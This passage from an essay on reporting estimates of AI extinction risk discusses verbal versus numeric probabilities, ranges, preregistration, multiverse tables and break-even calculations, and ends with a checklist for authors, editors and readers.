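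A Metaculus employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor have estimates of their own. They favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both positions depend on judgements of likelihood that they don't quantify. A reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to make sense if the risk is high. Officials who refuse to use probabilities still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger, so they rely on a guess that nobody else can examine.

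Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. The Metaculus employee gave the example of someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These answers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated figure. Nobody could have spotted the contradiction if the person had called the risk "remote" and the attack "unlikely".

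Vague words have misled governments. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how American military chiefs privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise numbers are worth having by rounding 888,328 forecasts of world events to the middle of one of seven equal bands. These bands are about as precise as the verbal scales American intelligence agencies use. Rounding made the average Brier score 1.9% worse across all forecasters and 40% worse for superforecasters.

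This is good evidence for using numbers in ordinary foreign policy, but the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. In the lowest band, from 0 to 14%, rounding made the superforecasters much less accurate but slightly improved the median result for forecasters as a whole. The extra precision in most people's small probabilities may therefore add no accuracy. Even the superforecasters' results don't show that anyone can tell a 0.38% risk from a 0.01% risk in 2100.

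The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses set phrases with published numerical meanings. For example, "likely" means at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. The IPCC separately states how confident it is, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words helped. A separate confidence rating would suit AI risk well, but the IPCC's phrases are too broad for it, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.38% and one in a million.

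Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that banning numbers would only force people such as Bengio to describe their views less clearly. A probability doesn't have to show how much someone knows. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask.

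A number can still be the wrong thing to discuss. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. He doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

### Asking about the evidence as well

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that officials should keep asking experts for the probability of a disaster, but should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

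Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. Suppose someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three alone, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But only one side in six definitely has a star, so the strength of the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance.

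Two people could agree about the strength of the evidence for an AI catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn's method calculates the probability by dividing the strength of the evidence for the event by the combined strength of the evidence for and against it. If both people rate the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%, but one rates the evidence against it at 49.95% and the other at 0.15%, their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose estimates were also 0.1% and 25%, did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

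The extra questions also give writers more numbers to choose from. Someone who rates the evidence for catastrophe at 0.1% and the evidence against it at 0.3% gets a probability of 25%, a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A sceptic could quote the Belief and a campaigner the Plausibility.

To combine several people's answers, an analyst must also choose a combination rule and decide whether to treat the rest of each person's confidence as ignorance or as evidence of safety. Depending on these choices, Lohn's calculations for two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe give a combined Belief of anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls such variation an important shortcoming. The two questions are still worth asking, but writers should report all three answers together.

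### Giving the range and the source's other figures

A milder rule is to report the spread of a source's answers and any other figure that would change the reader's impression. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from almost zero to 1%. A reader who saw only the medians, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, would not know that these ranges overlap, or that the top quarter of superforecasters gave higher estimates than the bottom quarter of AI experts.

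A range takes up space, and Dieckmann and colleagues found that readers may focus on whichever end suits them. Writers can reduce that problem by including the median and saying what share of the answers the range covers.

Writers can also misuse a range. "From 0.0001% to 99%" makes every estimate look silly, and "up to 25%" sounds alarming even if only one person said 25%. The range covering the middle half of the answers is harder to manipulate because a single extreme answer barely changes it.

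### Stating the event, the deadline and who answered

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, noticed that experts often make predictions too vague to check. According to Harford, Tetlock's solution was to define a measurable outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Defining the outcome still helps readers understand what a number means.

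Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

This rule adds only about a dozen words, but a writer can follow it in the text and still publish a misleading headline. A writer can also pick the definition that gives the answer they want and then state it honestly, since narrowly defined events get lower figures than loosely defined ones.

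The details need to appear every time the number does, because a restatement can change them, as Shendruk's did with Hubinger's deadline.

### Fixing the method in advance

Medical researchers have a similar problem with selection. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and other outcomes, and investigators who can choose which to report after seeing the results will often find a favorable one. Many now have to preregister their trials, which means publicly declaring the main outcome in advance.

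*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which the investigators could have presented as the main result if they hadn't declared a main outcome in advance.

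None of the earlier trials was preregistered and all of the later ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of preregistration from other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin show that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, which rules out tougher comparison treatments as the cause of the fall. A shortage of effective new heart drugs may still explain part of it.

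Investigators also depart from their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015. They found undeclared departures in 58, including 365 added outcomes not identified as new. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the main outcome.

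A vague plan may not help at all. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied experiments published in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They did find evidence of a reduction when researchers also filed a detailed analysis plan. Promising only to "review the published estimates" of AI risk therefore commits a writer to very little. A useful plan names the groups, the weights, the formula and the treatment of zeros.

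Some journals review a study's plan and agree to publish the results before anyone knows what they are. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 of these "registered reports" with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for creativity. An editor could similarly approve a writer's method for combining estimates before the writer does the calculation.

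Advance plans for reporting estimates work best for figures that don't exist yet. Investigators register a trial before they know its results, but writers already know the famous estimates of AI risk. A newspaper could decide now which question it will report from the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and that it will give the median and the middle half of the answers. Someone could still write several plans and reveal only the convenient one, unless they have to post each plan publicly with its date.

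### Showing every defensible choice

Researchers can also try all the reasonable methods and publish every result, which is called a multiverse analysis. In a 2018 project led by Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann, 29 teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. One team's result alone would not have shown how much the answer depended on that team's choices.

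The table does this for every equally weighted combination of the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and the safety leaders' 25%.

| Groups included | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 3% | 3% |
| Safety leaders | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Superforecasters and safety leaders | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| AI experts and safety leaders | 14% | 9.2% |
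| All three | 9.5% | 3.3% |

A policy worth having only when the risk is above 5% is justified in 6 of the 14 cells. If the threshold is 0.1% instead, the policy is justified in all 14, so there is no need to argue about the formula.

The share of cells that pass is not the probability that the policy is a good idea, and a writer can change that share by adding or removing rows. For example, without the three single-group rows, the policy with the 5% threshold passes in 4 of 8 cells, so "fewer than half" becomes "half". The method also can't correct for the safety leaders having answered a broader question.

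### Finding the break-even risk

Readers often need to know only whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular policy. The break-even risk is the level at which the expected benefit of a policy equals its cost:

break-even risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss averted)

Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk of a loss valued at $10 quadrillion. It breaks even if the probability of that loss without the policy is 50 billion / (0.01 × 10 quadrillion), which is 0.05%.

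| Risk | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25 trillion | $500 |
| 3% | $3 trillion | $60 |
| 0.38% | $380 billion | $7.60 |
| 0.05% | $50 billion | $1 |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | 20 cents |
| 0.0001% | $100 million | a fifth of a cent |

The superforecasters, AI experts and safety leaders would all support this policy if they accepted the assumptions. Only people with far lower estimates, such as the 0.01% that list-makers attribute to LeCun, would oppose it.

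But writers can also pick the assumptions. A loss of $10 quadrillion works out to $1.25 million for each person now alive. Valuing each life at $10 million lowers the break-even risk to about 0.006%, so even someone with an estimate of 0.01% should support the policy. If the policy removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even point at the original valuation rises to 5%, and only the safety leaders' figure is high enough to justify the policy. Gowers made the same kind of assumption when he supposed that mathematicians might cut the risk by 0.1%.

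A policy could also backfire, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do so. If there is a 60% chance that the policy cuts the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by a hundredth, the average reduction is a five-hundredth and the break-even risk rises to 0.25%. If the chances are equal, the policy isn't worth its cost at any level of risk.

The starting estimate may itself be wrong for deciding whether to adopt a policy. An official making that decision needs to know the risk without the policy, but as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, it is unclear what precautions forecasters assume people will take when they give a p(doom). If a forecaster gives a low estimate because they expect the policy to pass, that estimate is not a reason to reject the policy.

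Publishing the formula with low and high values for each input lets readers check the calculation themselves. They may also find that the decision doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk. For example, if a $50 billion policy would prevent $50 billion in ordinary cybercrime, it pays for itself even if the risk of extinction is zero.

### Letting an opponent choose the comparison

Writers are not always the best at finding evidence against their own views. Gowers admits that he avoided reading about extinction risk partly because he feared the moral responsibilities he would have if the arguments convinced him. A writer can address this by asking someone who disagrees to choose the estimate that will appear beside the writer's own.

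The evidence for this rule is indirect. Opponents in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came to understand each other's arguments, so an opponent should be able to spot missing figures even if neither changes their mind.

Finding a willing opponent takes time, and a writer can cheat by choosing a weak one. Opponents may also pick extreme figures, so readers would see one in a million beside 99% without learning that most people's estimates lie in between. It helps to require that the opponent's figure come from a survey of a named group about the same event.

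### Keeping a public record

A shared database of estimates would let readers see what a writer left out. Each entry would need the exact wording, date, respondents and any conditions. The database should include people who declined to give a number, and old entries should remain visible after people change their minds. Goldacre and colleagues could check trials against their original plans partly because trial registries keep earlier versions of each entry.

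The database needs funding for its upkeep, and whoever runs it can slant it by deciding whom to include. Published estimates also affect later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's medians could become anchors for future forecasters, especially in tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's answers. Estimates might then move closer together without any new evidence. Surveys could partly guard against this by asking respondents which published figures they had already seen.

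### Correcting errors openly

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials with undeclared departures from their plans. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. All five had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the trial reports failed to follow, so a promise to correct errors is weak evidence that anyone will correct them.

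Goldacre's team handled its own mistakes better. Readers of its published data found two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded, and the team acknowledged both. The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected its LEAP report after a reader spotted a mistake. Outsiders could find these errors because they could see the data or the question's wording.

Corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original, and they can be selective. An outlet that quickly fixes figures that are too high but ignores those that are too low will mislead its readers even if every correction is right. A public log of the correction requests it received, including the ones it rejected, would let readers see this pattern.

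### Two sentences rewritten

A sceptic might write, "The world's best forecasters put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at a mere 0.38%." A fairer version would be:

> In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. About a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

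A campaigner might write, "Experts warn of a one in four chance that AI will destroy humanity." That could become:

> In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, from any cause. Half of them answered between 14% and 50%. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI.

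The new versions are much longer than the originals. A writer with room for only one sentence can drop the comparison, but not the event, the date or the description of who answered.

### A checklist

Authors, before publishing an estimate:

- Put the event, deadline, conditions, respondents and type of average next to the number.
- Give the middle half of the answers and any figure from the same source that would change the reader's impression.
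- Write down the groups and the formula before combining estimates, and say which results you already knew.
- If the number supports a policy, give the break-even risk and the assumptions behind it.

Editors, before approving it:

- Compare the headline with the question that people answered.
- Ask someone who disagrees with the author which figure is missing.
- Attach any later correction to the original article.

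Readers, before relying on it:

- Run the four checks for selection described earlier (the source's other figures, omissions, the swap and equal standards).
- If the number supports a policy, try your own values in the break-even formula.
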